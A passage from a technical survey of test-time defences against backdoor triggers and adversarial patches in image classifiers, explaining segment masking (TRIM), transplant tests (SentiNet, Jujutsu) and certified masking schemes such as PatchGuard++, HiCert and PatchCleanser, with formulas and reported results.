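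To compute this difference, the system must prevent the trigger from slipping back in through squares that a mask left visible. It combines the reconstructions $\hat x_i$ using only the squares that each mask hid:

$$\tilde x = \frac{\sum_i h_i\odot\hat x_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 where mask $i$ hid the picture and 0 elsewhere, and the division is pixel by pixel. Together, the masks cover every square at least once, so the combined picture contains no original pixels.

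On CIFAR-10, the larger of two autoencoders raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 0.9% to 91.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 92.7%. On pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 69.5%. Clean accuracy fell just as much when Sun and colleagues protected a model that had no backdoor. With 100 classes, the fine detail that a reconstruction loses probably matters more for telling similar objects apart.

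### Testing one segment at a time with TRIM

TRIM, the black-box detector that covers one segment at a time, combines the search for a trigger with repair in a simpler way. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe these steps:

1. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, divides the picture into regions without being told what to look for. TRIM removes tiny segments and merges those that overlap heavily.
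2. TRIM discards any segment that covers more than 25% of the picture, since it is probably the main object or the background.
3. It refills each remaining segment separately, which gives one masked copy per segment. It uses Telea's algorithm for small pictures and Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, for large ones.
4. It classifies every masked copy and flags the segments whose removal changes the label.
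5. It joins all the flagged segments into one mask, repairs the original picture once and classifies the result.

If $f(x)$ is the original label, $\tilde x_i$ is the copy with segment $i$ refilled and $M_i$ marks the pixels in that segment, the final mask is

$$M = \bigvee_{i\,:\,f(\tilde x_i)\neq f(x)} M_i .$$

The symbol $\bigvee$ means that $M$ includes every pixel in at least one flagged segment. In one example, a yellow square in the corner made a classifier label a cassette player as a "tench", a kind of fish. Removing the player's door, a computer mouse and a sheet of paper in turn did not change the label, but removing the yellow square changed it back to "cassette player".

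The paper is inconsistent about the last step. The main text describes repairing all the flagged segments together, but an appendix describes a single repair that removes only the first trigger detected. The discrepancy could matter only if an input contains more than one trigger.

TRIM also keeps a cache so that it does not have to test familiar regions again. A separate network, ResNet-18, turns each segment into a list of numbers $z$ that describes its appearance. TRIM stores these lists in two groups, one for harmless segments and one for triggers, and compares each new segment with them:

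$$\kappa(z_i,z_j) = \exp\left(-\gamma\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2\right)$$

The result is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by $\gamma$. If it exceeds 0.9, TRIM reuses the earlier verdict. After 1,000 pictures, 10.2% of segments on CIFAR-10 and 27.7% on ImageNet-10, a set of larger pictures in ten classes, still needed refilling. Reusing verdicts reduces the running time, most of which goes into diffusion.

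The cache can also repeat mistakes. In a test on ImageNet-10, lowering the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 reduced clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9%, probably because harmless segments began to match stored triggers and TRIM removed them without testing.

### How well TRIM works

For their main test, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy trained ResNet-50 classifiers with triggers in 10% of the training pictures. They used five types of attack and ran TRIM with five random seeds. The table gives averages over the attacks.

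| Dataset | Attack success without TRIM | Attack success with TRIM | Clean accuracy without TRIM | Clean accuracy with TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.94% | 3.77% | 91.89% | 85.83% |
| ImageNet-10 | 78.45% | 5.06% | 81.58% | 76.81% |

One of the ImageNet-10 attacks succeeded only 10.46% of the time without a defence, so it is a weak test of TRIM, which reduced the rate to 5.90%. Excluding that attack, TRIM reduces the average attack success rate on ImageNet-10 from 95.45% to 4.85%, a larger reduction than in the published average.

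TRIM also compared well with three other defences. On CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad, which shrinks the picture and pads its borders, had the next lowest average attack success at 8.82%, but its clean accuracy was only 73.34%.

TRIM loses accuracy on clean pictures because it flags a small segment as a trigger and removes it if that segment decides the label, as the digits on a speed-limit sign do. In an additional test on German road signs with one type of trigger, TRIM cut attack success from 99.21% to 4.22%, but clean accuracy fell from 96.98% to 87.78%.

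The 25% limit on segment size is meant to protect clean content. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried other limits and recorded how often attacks still succeeded and how often the repair visibly damaged clean pictures.

| Largest segment tested | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: damaged clean pictures | ImageNet-10: attack success | ImageNet-10: damaged clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the picture | 7.5% | 2.30% | 10.5% | 0.60% |
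| 20% | 2.1% | 2.77% | 3.2% | 1.00% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 3.18% | 3.0% | 1.60% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 3.75% | 6.2% | 2.70% |
| 100% | 8.5% | 5.00% | 10.6% | 4.50% |

A low limit misses more triggers, and a high limit damages more clean pictures. Trigger size alone cannot explain the misses, because a 3×3-pixel trigger, the size used in the main test, covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture. The segmentation network probably sometimes joins the trigger to a larger object, and a low limit then excludes both. It is less clear why attack success rises again when the limit is above 30%, since TRIM then tests more segments.

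Another test suggests that the limit can matter much more. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied a "segmentation ratio", which seems to play the same role, on part of ImageNet-10 with a 24×24-pixel trigger. Clean accuracy fell from 78.5% at a ratio of 0.15 to 62.0% at 0.35 and 38.2% at 0.50. A defender should therefore tune the limit on their own clean pictures instead of assuming that 25% is safe.

TRIM reduced the success of an attack named Blended to about 6% on both datasets, but a pattern spread over the whole picture can't fit into one segment, because the limit keeps each segment below 25% of the picture. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains how TRIM would remove such a pattern. Refilling a few segments might weaken the pattern enough to change the label, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy argue for triggers made of several separate parts.

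The trigger may also have been small. The caption to the main results gives a trigger size of 3×3 pixels, with no exception for Blended, and Sun and colleagues used the name "Blended" for a patch of faint noise in one corner. The result is therefore weak evidence that TRIM can handle a trigger spread over the whole picture.

### Repairing an input or rejecting it

SentiNet and STRIP flag suspicious inputs, but someone else has to decide what to do with them. This is reasonable for a face recogniser at a door, where a guard can check the visitor. Doan and colleagues argue that a self-driving car often cannot discard an input, because it still has to respond to the sign in front of it. Repairing the input gives the car a label it can act on.

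Repair also changes what happens after a mistake. If a detector rejects a clean picture, someone has to check it. If a repair system alters the same picture, the classifier may still label it correctly, so nobody has to step in. But if the repair destroys the evidence for the right label, the system may act on a wrong label without warning. A defender can reduce this risk by recording every case where the repair changes the label, and by slowing the car down or asking for a second image when it does.

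Guan, Liang and He (2023), in *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, object that removing triggers from individual inputs slows every prediction and leaves the backdoor in place. They repair the model instead. Their method uses a batch of 100 pictures, some with triggers, to estimate which neurons the backdoor depends on, then removes those neurons. In tests with seven attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, average attack success fell from 88.18% to 2.32%, and accuracy fell from 92.31% to 89.67%.

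This approach requires access to the model's internals and enough attacked pictures to find the right neurons. It also does not help against adversarial patches, which work without backdoor neurons. A defender who cannot retrain the model therefore still has to deal with the patch in each picture.

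## Moving the suspect region onto clean images

When masking a region changes the prediction, the region may be an attack or just an ordinary part of the object. The transplant test distinguishes the two by pasting the region onto unrelated clean images. A sticker made to work on any road sign has to override the rest of the image, so it should force its label wherever the defender pastes it. But if the defender pastes a dog's ear into the corner of a photograph of a bus, the classifier should still predict "bus".

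### SentiNet's two measurements

SentiNet, which Chou and colleagues built around this test, starts from the candidate regions that it has cut out with the help of heatmaps. Let $r$ be one of these regions and $y$ the label of the suspect picture. SentiNet pastes $r$ onto each picture $x$ in a set $X$ of 100 clean pictures and counts how many take the suspect label. As a share, this is

$$F(r)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{prediction}(x\leftarrow r)=y\big].$$

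Here $x\leftarrow r$ is the picture $x$ with $r$ pasted onto it, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

This share is hard to interpret when the region is large. A stop sign that fills half the frame covers most of any picture it lands on, so the classifier sees little except a stop sign. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with an inert pattern of the same shape, usually random noise, and records the classifier's average confidence in its top label:

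$$C(r)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_k f(x\leftarrow s_r)_k$$

where $s_r$ is the noise cut to the shape of $r$. A small area of noise leaves the clean picture recognisable, so $C$ stays high. A large area hides the object, and $C$ falls. If a region forces its label on many pictures and $C$ is high, the content of the region is probably responsible. If $C$ is low, mere obstruction could explain the changed labels.

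The control works only if the noise does not itself push the classifier towards any particular class. A defender can choose the pattern after the network is trained and test it on clean images before using it. Chou and colleagues compared random noise with a checkerboard on a face recogniser, and SentiNet caught 99.2% of attacks with either pattern.

### A worked example

Suppose a defender tests three regions on 100 clean photographs of street scenes and gets these invented results.

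| Region | Share of its picture | Clean pictures that take its label | Average confidence with noise instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker that causes "speed limit" | 5% | 94 | 0.90 |
| Lettering from an ordinary stop sign | 5% | 6 | 0.91 |
| Whole stop sign, photographed close up | 50% | 88 | 0.35 |

The sticker is the only region with high values for both the count and the confidence. Using the count alone would also flag the large stop sign, and using the confidence alone would not distinguish the sticker from the lettering.

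To decide how high is too high, SentiNet fits a boundary to clean data only, because a defender may have no examples of the attack:

1. It takes both measurements for regions from clean pictures and plots each pair as a point.
2. It divides the horizontal axis into intervals and keeps the highest point in each.
3. It fits a curve to these points by least squares.
4. Some clean points still lie beyond the curve. SentiNet uses their average distance from it as a tolerance.
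5. It flags a new picture if its point lies beyond the curve by more than the tolerance.

In the example, let the curve be $C = 0.95-0.6F^2$ and the tolerance 0.05. For the lettering, $F$ is 0.06 and the curve is at about 0.95, so its confidence of 0.91 is below the curve. The large stop sign's confidence of 0.35 is also below the curve, which is at 0.49 there. The sticker's confidence of 0.90 is far above the curve, which is at 0.42 there. Its shortest distance from the curve is about 0.34, which exceeds the tolerance, so SentiNet flags it.

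The procedure allows some false alarms by design. The tolerance is an average, so some of the clean points used to fit the curve will usually lie farther outside the curve than the tolerance.

### How well SentiNet worked

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three networks that other researchers had published. The first was a face recogniser whose weights had been altered after its original training so that a small square produced the label "A.J. Buckley". The second was a road-sign detector that had learned during training to call a stop sign with a yellow flower on it a warning sign. The third was an untampered ImageNet classifier, which they attacked with Brown and colleagues' toaster patch. The results date from 2018 to 2020.

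| Task | Attacked pictures that fooled the network | Of these, flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser | 368 of 400 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road-sign detector | 134 of 145 | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet, one patch | 338 of 400 | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, two patches | 369 of 400 | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, printed patch on video | 541 of 541 | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The detection rates count only attacks that had already fooled the network, so they do not show how often SentiNet would detect a failed attempt. This restriction makes sense for a defender who cares about harm.

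On faces, clean and attacked pictures formed two well-separated groups. Regions from clean pictures changed few labels, and the rare ones that changed many had low confidence scores with noise, as the control is meant to ensure. On road signs, the points were scattered and both kinds of picture crossed the boundary. If the coarser heatmap caused this, the extra parts of the sign in each region would have affected both measurements by changing what the defender pastes and how much of the clean picture it hides.

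For the video test, Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed toaster patch beside it. The undefended network classified all 610 clean frames correctly and all 541 attacked frames incorrectly. SentiNet detected the patch in 93.7% of the attacked frames and accepted 90.2% of the clean ones. When they took a majority vote over every ten frames, SentiNet accepted the whole clean video and rejected the whole attacked one. However, the test involved only one object and one patch. Neighbouring frames also look alike, so a mistake in one frame is likely to recur in the next.

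### Jujutsu's transplant and repair

Jujutsu adds a repair to the transplant test, and the repair doubles as a second check for false alarms. Chen and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Jujutsu draws a box around the most salient part of the picture, covering about 20% of it.
2. It picks two random pictures from a set of 1,000 clean ones and pastes the contents of the box over the least salient part of each.
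3. If both copies take the suspect picture's label, it treats the picture as attacked. Otherwise it accepts the original label.
4. In a picture that it treats as attacked, it erases some or all of the pixels in the box, and a GAN reconstructs them.
5. It classifies the repaired picture. If the label has changed, Jujutsu reports an attack and returns the new label. If not, it dismisses the alarm and keeps the original label.

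Jujutsu has no inert-pattern control, but it reduces obstruction by pasting the box where it is least likely to hide anything important. Chen and colleagues give an example in which part of a sloth bear image caused a false alarm when they pasted it at a random place in a clean image, but not when they pasted it at the least salient place. On ImageNet, choosing the least salient place reduced the false positive rate from 2.9% to 1.55%, while the detection rate fell only from 99.1% to 98.4%.

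Requiring agreement between several clean pictures also reduces false alarms but lowers the detection rate. With both stages running on ImageNet, one clean picture gave a detection rate of 98.8% and a false positive rate of 4.8%. The figures were 97.6% and 1.8% with two pictures, and 96.4% and 0.8% with three. Detection falls because an adversarial patch occasionally fails on a particular picture, and a single failure makes Jujutsu miss the attack.

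The main test used square patches in random positions. The table averages the results for patches filling 5%, 6% and 7% of the picture, with all the pixels in the box erased before repair. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, CelebA contains celebrities' faces, and Places365 contains scenes such as patios and restaurants.

| Dataset | Attacked pictures flagged by transplant | Clean pictures flagged by transplant | Attacked pictures flagged after repair | Clean pictures flagged after repair | Attacked pictures labelled correctly after repair |
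|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.9% | 4.0% | 96.9% | 1.7% | 77.5% |
| ImageNette | 99.9% | 8.8% | 99.7% | 0.9% | 95.5% |
| CelebA | 87.8% | 0.0% | 87.8% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Places365 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 0.2% | 81.4% |

The transplant raised more false alarms on the two object datasets because the box can hold a whole object, such as a small bird. In one case, Jujutsu pasted a box containing a chihuahua beside a wading bird, and the classifier labeled the result "chihuahua", which was reasonable for a picture containing both animals. A box from a face or a landscape holds only a fragment, which rarely makes the classifier give another picture the same label.

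Repair removes most of these false alarms while losing almost no detections, but the results depend on how much of the box Jujutsu erases. Averaged over the four datasets, the detection rate was 95.9% and the false positive rate 0.7% when Jujutsu erased every pixel, compared with 91.8% and 0.4% when it erased half. When it erased only a quarter, detection fell to 38%, because enough of the patch remained to preserve the attacker's label in the repaired picture and Jujutsu classified real attacks as false alarms.

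The last column of the table shows how often repair recovers a correct label that the classifier once gave, because Chen and colleagues define an attacked picture as one that the classifier labelled correctly before they added the patch. This seems to be why Jujutsu labelled 81.4% of attacked pictures correctly on Places365, although the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures was only 54.5%. Recovery was hardest on CelebA, where the GAN had to rebuild a particular person's features.

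CelebA also had the lowest detection rate, which came from the smallest patches. Patches filling 5% of the picture fooled the face recogniser only 83.2% of the time, and the transplant test flagged 69.1% of the pictures carrying them. When the patches filled 7%, they worked 99.4% of the time and the test flagged 99.1% of the pictures. A patch that often fails on new faces will also often fail on the defender's clean pictures, so the test is best at catching strong attacks.

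Chen and colleagues also tested the method without the transplant, relying on repair alone and counting any changed label as an alarm. The false positive rate was 44%. A changed prediction is therefore very ambiguous even with a good reconstruction, but two clean images are enough to resolve most of the ambiguity.

Chen and colleagues also compared Jujutsu with two earlier defences on ImageNet. SentiNet flagged 7.7% of clean pictures, compared with 1.7% for Jujutsu, and they attribute the difference to SentiNet pasting regions at random places. STRIP, which blends whole pictures together, caught only about 6% of the patches, because a patch stops working when blending makes it partly transparent. Transplanting the patch avoids this problem by keeping it intact.

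For a physical test, Chen and colleagues filmed a mobile phone with a printed patch beside it. The patch looked larger on camera, so they enlarged the box to about 40% of the picture. With half of the box erased, Jujutsu detected 95.9% of the attacks, flagged 3.0% of clean frames and labelled 95.3% of the attacked frames correctly. Erasing the whole box detected no more attacks and lowered the share of attacked frames labelled correctly to 81.9%, because the GAN had too much to rebuild.

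### Choosing the clean pictures

The transplant test needs clean pictures of the kind the classifier normally handles. A picture that already has the suspect label will appear to confirm the attack whatever the defender pastes onto it. This may explain some of Jujutsu's false alarms on ImageNette, where about one in ten clean pictures belongs to the same class as the suspect picture. A defender can avoid the problem by leaving such pictures out.

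The pictures should also cover all the other classes. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, trained six backdoored classifiers on CIFAR-10. For three of them, they put the triggers on training pictures from every class except the target, and for the other three, on pictures from a single class. When they added the triggers to clean test pictures from the same classes, the classifiers predicted the attacker's label between 94% and almost 100% of the time. This supports the assumption behind the transplant test, but only for those classes.

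Suppose a trigger works on only one class out of ten. The model would then give the attacker's label to about 10 of SentiNet's 100 clean pictures, which might be too few to cross the boundary. Jujutsu's two random pictures would both come from the vulnerable class only 1% of the time. A defender who suspects such a backdoor could count the changed labels separately for each class.

A few contaminated pictures do little harm to the test if the defender uses many pictures. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) describes a transplant test for cleaning a training set, rather than for checking inputs to a finished model. The pictures had no labels, so the researchers grouped similar ones into clusters. They then pasted each suspect patch onto 1,000 pictures and counted how many moved to the cluster that the patch came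 from. These 1,000 pictures came from the contaminated training set, in which about 0.5% carried a trigger, so only about five of them would carry one, too few to affect the count much. For one network, 99.5% of the 20 highest-scoring pictures contained the trigger.

### What kind of trigger the test can find

The trigger must also work on more than one input, so the test can miss triggers made for a single picture. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) adds that SentiNet needs extra test images and handles only image classification with convolutional networks. The last restriction comes from the heatmaps, because the transplant itself needs only the model's outputs.

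*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) uses 30 clean pictures and the labels the model returns instead of heatmaps. The method doesn't look for the trigger. It cuts out the centre of the picture in 16 sizes and pastes in both directions between the suspect picture and the clean ones.

| What they paste | What they count | Result that suggests a trigger |
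|---|---|---|
| Centre of the suspect picture onto clean ones | copies that take the suspect label | high |
| Centre of the suspect picture onto clean ones | copies that keep their own label | low |
| Centres of clean pictures onto the suspect one | copies that keep the suspect label | high |
| Centres of clean pictures onto the suspect one | copies that take the clean picture's label | low |

The first two counts can reveal a trigger inside the central region. The other two can reveal one in a corner, because the clean centre covers the real object but not the trigger.

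Counting how many labels change also helps when a trigger does not always produce the same label. One of their backdoors makes a handwritten-digit classifier output the next digit up. The trigger changes the label of a 3 to "4", but when added to a clean picture of a 7, it changes the label to "8". SentiNet's count of matching labels would miss this, but the second count in the table could reveal it.

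A fifth measurement records how often the suspect label persists under random noise. Fu and colleagues compute all five measurements on the clean pictures and train detectors to recognise unusual values, so they also need no attacked examples. Across 15 triggers, their AUC ranged from 0.92 to 0.99, while STRIP's ranged from 0.40 to 0.97.

Pasting worked poorly against WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture, so no region contains the trigger without parts of the real object. With only the four pasting measurements, the AUC was 0.51 on CIFAR-10, no better than chance, and 0.75 on German road signs. Adding the noise measurement raised these values to 0.92 and 0.99.

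### Confirming a region without a transplant

A defender without clean pictures can fall back on a limit on segment size, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do in TRIM. Robots pose a different problem, because they produce long series of movements instead of one label that a defender could compare across pictures. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, describe a defence for models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's actions. It calculates a score $R$ from the model's internal state and uses clean runs to set an upper limit $\tau$ for normal behaviour. If an image $x$ exceeds the limit, the defence masks small candidate regions and accepts a region $S$ as the trigger only if

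$$R(x\text{ with }S\text{ masked})\le\tau .$$

Masking a region must therefore bring the model back to normal, which is a stricter condition than changing its output. If no region meets this condition, the system switches to a fail-safe mode. Otherwise, it fills in the region and lets the robot continue. In simulated tasks with one type of backdoor, this reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 7.0%.

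This method does not require the trigger to work on other images, but the defender needs access to the model's internal state and clean runs from the robot's own surroundings. The trigger must also be small, since the candidate regions cover at most about 6% of the image.

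## Covering every possible place to obtain a guarantee

Most of the methods so far must first find the suspect region. A covering mask set removes this step because, wherever a patch up to a chosen size appears, at least one mask hides it. A defender can then prove for a particular picture that no such patch can get past the check, whatever the patch looks like.

To guarantee detection, the defender must cover every place where a patch could be. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) attacked an undefended classifier of handwritten digits by trying a 6×6-pixel patch in every position. They could make the classifier give a label chosen in advance for 45% of the pictures, and these pictures had an average of 41 positions where a patch worked.

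### Building a covering mask set

As before, $p$ marks the patch area with 1s, and a mask $m$ marks the area it covers with 0s. A set of masks $\mathcal M$ covers a set of possible patch areas $\mathcal P$ if

$$\text{for every } p\in\mathcal P \text{ there is an } m\in\mathcal M \text{ with } m\odot p = 0 .$$

The obvious set has a mask of the patch's own size in every position. A 32-pixel patch has 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 possible positions along each side of a 224-pixel picture, so this set would need 193² = 37,249 masks. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use far fewer by making each mask larger than the patch. For a picture of width $n$, a patch of width $a$ and a budget of $k$ masks along each side, they calculate the spacing $s$ between masks and the width $w$ of each mask:

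$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-a+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad w = a+s-1$$

With $n=224$, $a=32$ and $k=6$, the spacing is ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 pixels and the masks are 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. Their left edges are at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last mask starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it fits inside the picture. The same six positions apply from top to bottom, which gives 36 masks.

This width is enough to hide the patch wherever it starts. The mask over pixels 0 to 63 hides any patch that starts at pixel 32 or earlier, because that patch ends at pixel 63 or earlier. The next mask starts at pixel 33, so it hides a patch that starts there. The same reasoning applies to each pair of neighbouring masks, and separately to the vertical direction.

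Some of the methods below also cover the picture with two masks at once. The 36 masks form 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs, so there are 666 copies with one or two masks. A smaller budget reduces this number but makes each mask larger.

| Masks along each side | Spacing | Mask width | Share of picture hidden by one mask | Single masks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 pixels | 128 pixels | 33% | 4 | 6 |
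| 3 | 65 pixels | 96 pixels | 18% | 9 | 36 |
| 4 | 49 pixels | 80 pixels | 13% | 16 | 120 |
| 6 | 33 pixels | 64 pixels | 8% | 36 | 630 |

Larger masks hide more of the object, so the defender pays for fewer masks with weaker guarantees.

### Why agreement guarantees detection

The simplest detector compares the label of the whole picture with the label of every masked copy and raises a warning if any differ. If the classifier gives the true label $y$ to every masked copy of a clean picture $x$, then the detector raises a warning for every patched version $x'$ that gets a wrong label and whose patch is within the size limit.

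The proof takes a few lines. Some mask $m$ in the set covers the whole patch, so $m\odot x' = m\odot x$ and the classifier must give both copies the same label. Since the patch is harmful, the label of $x'$ itself is not $y$, and therefore

$$\text{prediction}(m\odot x') = \text{prediction}(m\odot x) = y \neq \text{prediction}(x') .$$

The two labels differ, so the detector raises a warning. An attacker who knows the model, the masks and the rule may be able to control the label of every copy in which part of the patch is visible, but not the label of the copy that hides the whole patch. The proof does not depend on how the classifier learned, so it applies to backdoor triggers within the size limit as well as to adversarial patches.

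This result is a certified detection. The defender establishes it before deployment, using clean test pictures with known labels. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof holds.

Under this rule, a correctly labelled picture causes a false alarm exactly when the defender cannot certify it, because at least one of its masked copies gets a different label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* tested the rule on ImageNet with 36 masks and a patch covering 2% of the picture. The classifier labelled 82.5% of the clean pictures correctly, and the rule certified 69.3%. The other 13.2 points are false alarms, or 16.0% of the correctly labelled pictures. On German road signs, the classifier was right 97.5% of the time but the rule certified only 74.3%, so almost a quarter of the correctly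 labelled signs would cause false alarms.

ViP and PatchCensor, two detectors built on vision transformers, require the masked copies of a clean picture to match the classifier's own label rather than the true one. This makes no difference when the classifier is right. But if the classifier already mistakes a cliff sign for a no-limit sign, an attacker might keep the wrong label and add a patch that suppresses the warning, which a guarantee covering only label changes does not rule out.

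### Minority Reports and PatchGuard++

Minority Reports, by McCoyd and colleagues, is an early version of this idea for small pictures. To stop a 5×5-pixel patch, it slides a 7×7 grey square across a 28×28 picture one pixel at a time, which produces a 22×22 grid of predictions. The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so a 3×3 block of neighbouring positions hides the patch completely. If all nine predictions in a 3×3 block of the grid agree, the block counts as a vote for that label. Otherwise, it is not counted. The system raises an alarm if there are votes for more than one label.

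If the classifier handles covered pictures well, it predicts the true label when a block hides the patch. If it predicts the attacker's label with another block, the predictions conflict and the system raises an alarm. Otherwise, the system returns the true label.

Voting in blocks also reduces false alarms from ordinary mistakes. A clean picture causes a false alarm only if the classifier makes the same mistake in nine neighbouring positions, whereas one mistake is enough under the simpler rule. McCoyd and colleagues relax the condition further by dropping the lowest of the nine confidence scores and averaging the rest. A block votes for a label if this average reaches a threshold such as 0.9. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but can miss more attacks. They also train the classifier on partly covered pictures and give it an extra input that marks the covered pixels, which should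 reduce the bias that masks can cause.

Sliding the mask one pixel at a time takes too much computation for large pictures. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, solve this by masking the network's internal features instead of the picture, so the network has to extract the features only once. Their network, BagNet-33, calculates each feature from a window only 33 pixels wide, and a patch can therefore affect only the features whose windows overlap it. If the windows are $r$ pixels wide and $t$ pixels apart, a mask that hides every feature affected by a patch of width $a$ must be

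$$\left\lceil \frac{a+r-1}{t} \right\rceil$$

features wide. For a 32-pixel patch and windows 8 pixels apart, this is ⌈64/8⌉ = 8 features.

PatchGuard++ also ignores disagreements that might be noise, raising a warning only if a masked prediction differs from the original one and has a confidence above a threshold $\tau$. This makes the certificate stricter, because every masked prediction of the clean picture must now be correct and have a confidence above $\tau$. The proof still works because the mask that hides the patch gives the same label and confidence as it would on the clean picture.

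The table shows results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the picture. A false alarm on a clean picture counts as an error in the clean accuracy.

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62.9% | 28.0% |
| 0.5 | 60.9% | 39.0% |
| 0.3 | 56.1% | 45.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raises certified accuracy by 11 points and reduces clean accuracy by only 2. On CIFAR-10, Xiang and Mittal report a certified accuracy of up to 76.3% for PatchGuard++ and 77.6% for Minority Reports, both with a clean accuracy of about 78%. The main weakness of PatchGuard++ is its network, whose small windows limit what each feature can recognise. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers of the time already had accuracies of 80% to 90%.

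### Certifying pictures whose masked copies disagree

The simple agreement rule and PatchGuard++ cannot certify a picture if even one masked copy gets the wrong label. For example, some masked copies of a 50 km/h sign may keep the label "50" while others get "100". An attacker can place a patch under one of the masks that produce "100" and design it so that the whole picture and all the other copies also get "100". The detector does not flag the attack because all the labels agree.

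HiCert, which *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* introduced in December 2025, can certify many of these pictures by treating low confidence as a warning sign. It raises a warning in two situations:

- A masked copy gets a different label from the whole picture.
- A masked copy gets the same label as the whole picture, but with a confidence below $\tau$.

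HiCert certifies a clean picture if every masked copy with a wrong label has a confidence below $\tau$. This is enough because one mask hides the patch, so the copy it produces from the attacked picture has the same label and confidence as the one from the clean picture. If that label is correct, it differs from the attacker's label and HiCert raises a warning. If it is wrong, its confidence is below $\tau$, and HiCert raises a warning either because the label differs from the attacker's or because it matches with low confidence.

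Suppose $\tau$ is 0.8 and none of the "100" copies of the clean sign has a confidence above 0.55. An attacker may make all the labels "100", but the copy that hides the patch still has a confidence of at most 0.55, so HiCert raises a warning. If one of those copies had a confidence of 0.85, HiCert could not certify the sign.

PatchGuard++ does the opposite and ignores masked copies that give low-confidence predictions. The next table compares the rules on ImageNet, using the same classifier, the same 36 masks and a 2% patch. The classifier's clean accuracy is 82.5%, counting correct labels with or without a warning.

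| Rule | Certified accuracy | Correctly labelled clean pictures flagged | Accuracy on unflagged clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ rule, threshold 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 84.7% |
| Simple agreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 91.3% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 94.3% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 97.5% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 98.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9, HiCert's certified accuracy is only 0.1 points below its clean accuracy, compared with a gap of 9.1 points for ViP, the best earlier detector. But HiCert achieves this by flagging 83.4% of the clean pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Out of 1,000 clean pictures, the classifier labels 825 correctly, and HiCert lets only about 137 of those through without a warning. At a threshold of 1, HiCert would certify every picture and flag every input, so a small gap alone doesn't show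 that a detector is useful.

A threshold of 0.5 is a more reasonable trade-off. It adds 8.6 points of certified accuracy over simple agreement and raises the false alarm rate by 9.6 points. HiCert also flags more of the clean pictures that the classifier mislabels. Simple agreement gives no warning for 37.9% of them, while HiCert gives none for 21.3% at a threshold of 0.5 and 6.1% at 0.8.

Most pictures that HiCert cannot certify even at 0.9 are of two kinds. Some contain objects from different classes, so hiding one makes the classifier confident about another. Others contain a single object whose meaning changes when a mask hides part of it. These are also the pictures that make a changed prediction ambiguous in the basic check.

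### Double masking to recover the label

If a system rejects every input that causes a warning, an attacker who only wants to disrupt it can trigger warnings on purpose. Certified recovery avoids this by proving that the defence returns the right label even when a patch is present. PatchCleanser achieves it with two rounds of masking:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks and classifies the copies. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
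2. If they disagree, it identifies the most common label and every copy with a different label.
3. It takes each of these dissenting copies in turn and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If all the resulting labels match the dissenting copy's label, it returns that label.
4. If no dissenting copy passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a sticker on a stop sign makes the model predict "speed limit". In the first round, the model might label 34 masked copies "speed limit", a copy with the whole sticker hidden "stop", and a copy with half the sticker hidden "yield". When PatchCleanser adds second masks to the "yield" copy, one of them hides the whole sticker and produces "stop", so the labels disagree and PatchCleanser discards "yield". When it adds second masks to the "stop" copy, every label is "stop" because the sticker is already hidden.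 PatchCleanser therefore returns "stop", even though 34 of the 36 first-round labels were "speed limit".

Xiang and colleagues certify a clean picture if the classifier gives the true label to every copy with one or two masks. They prove that PatchCleanser cannot then return a wrong label at any step:

- The first round cannot agree on a wrong label, because one mask hides the patch and its copy gets the true label.
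- A dissenting copy with a wrong label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and produces the true label.
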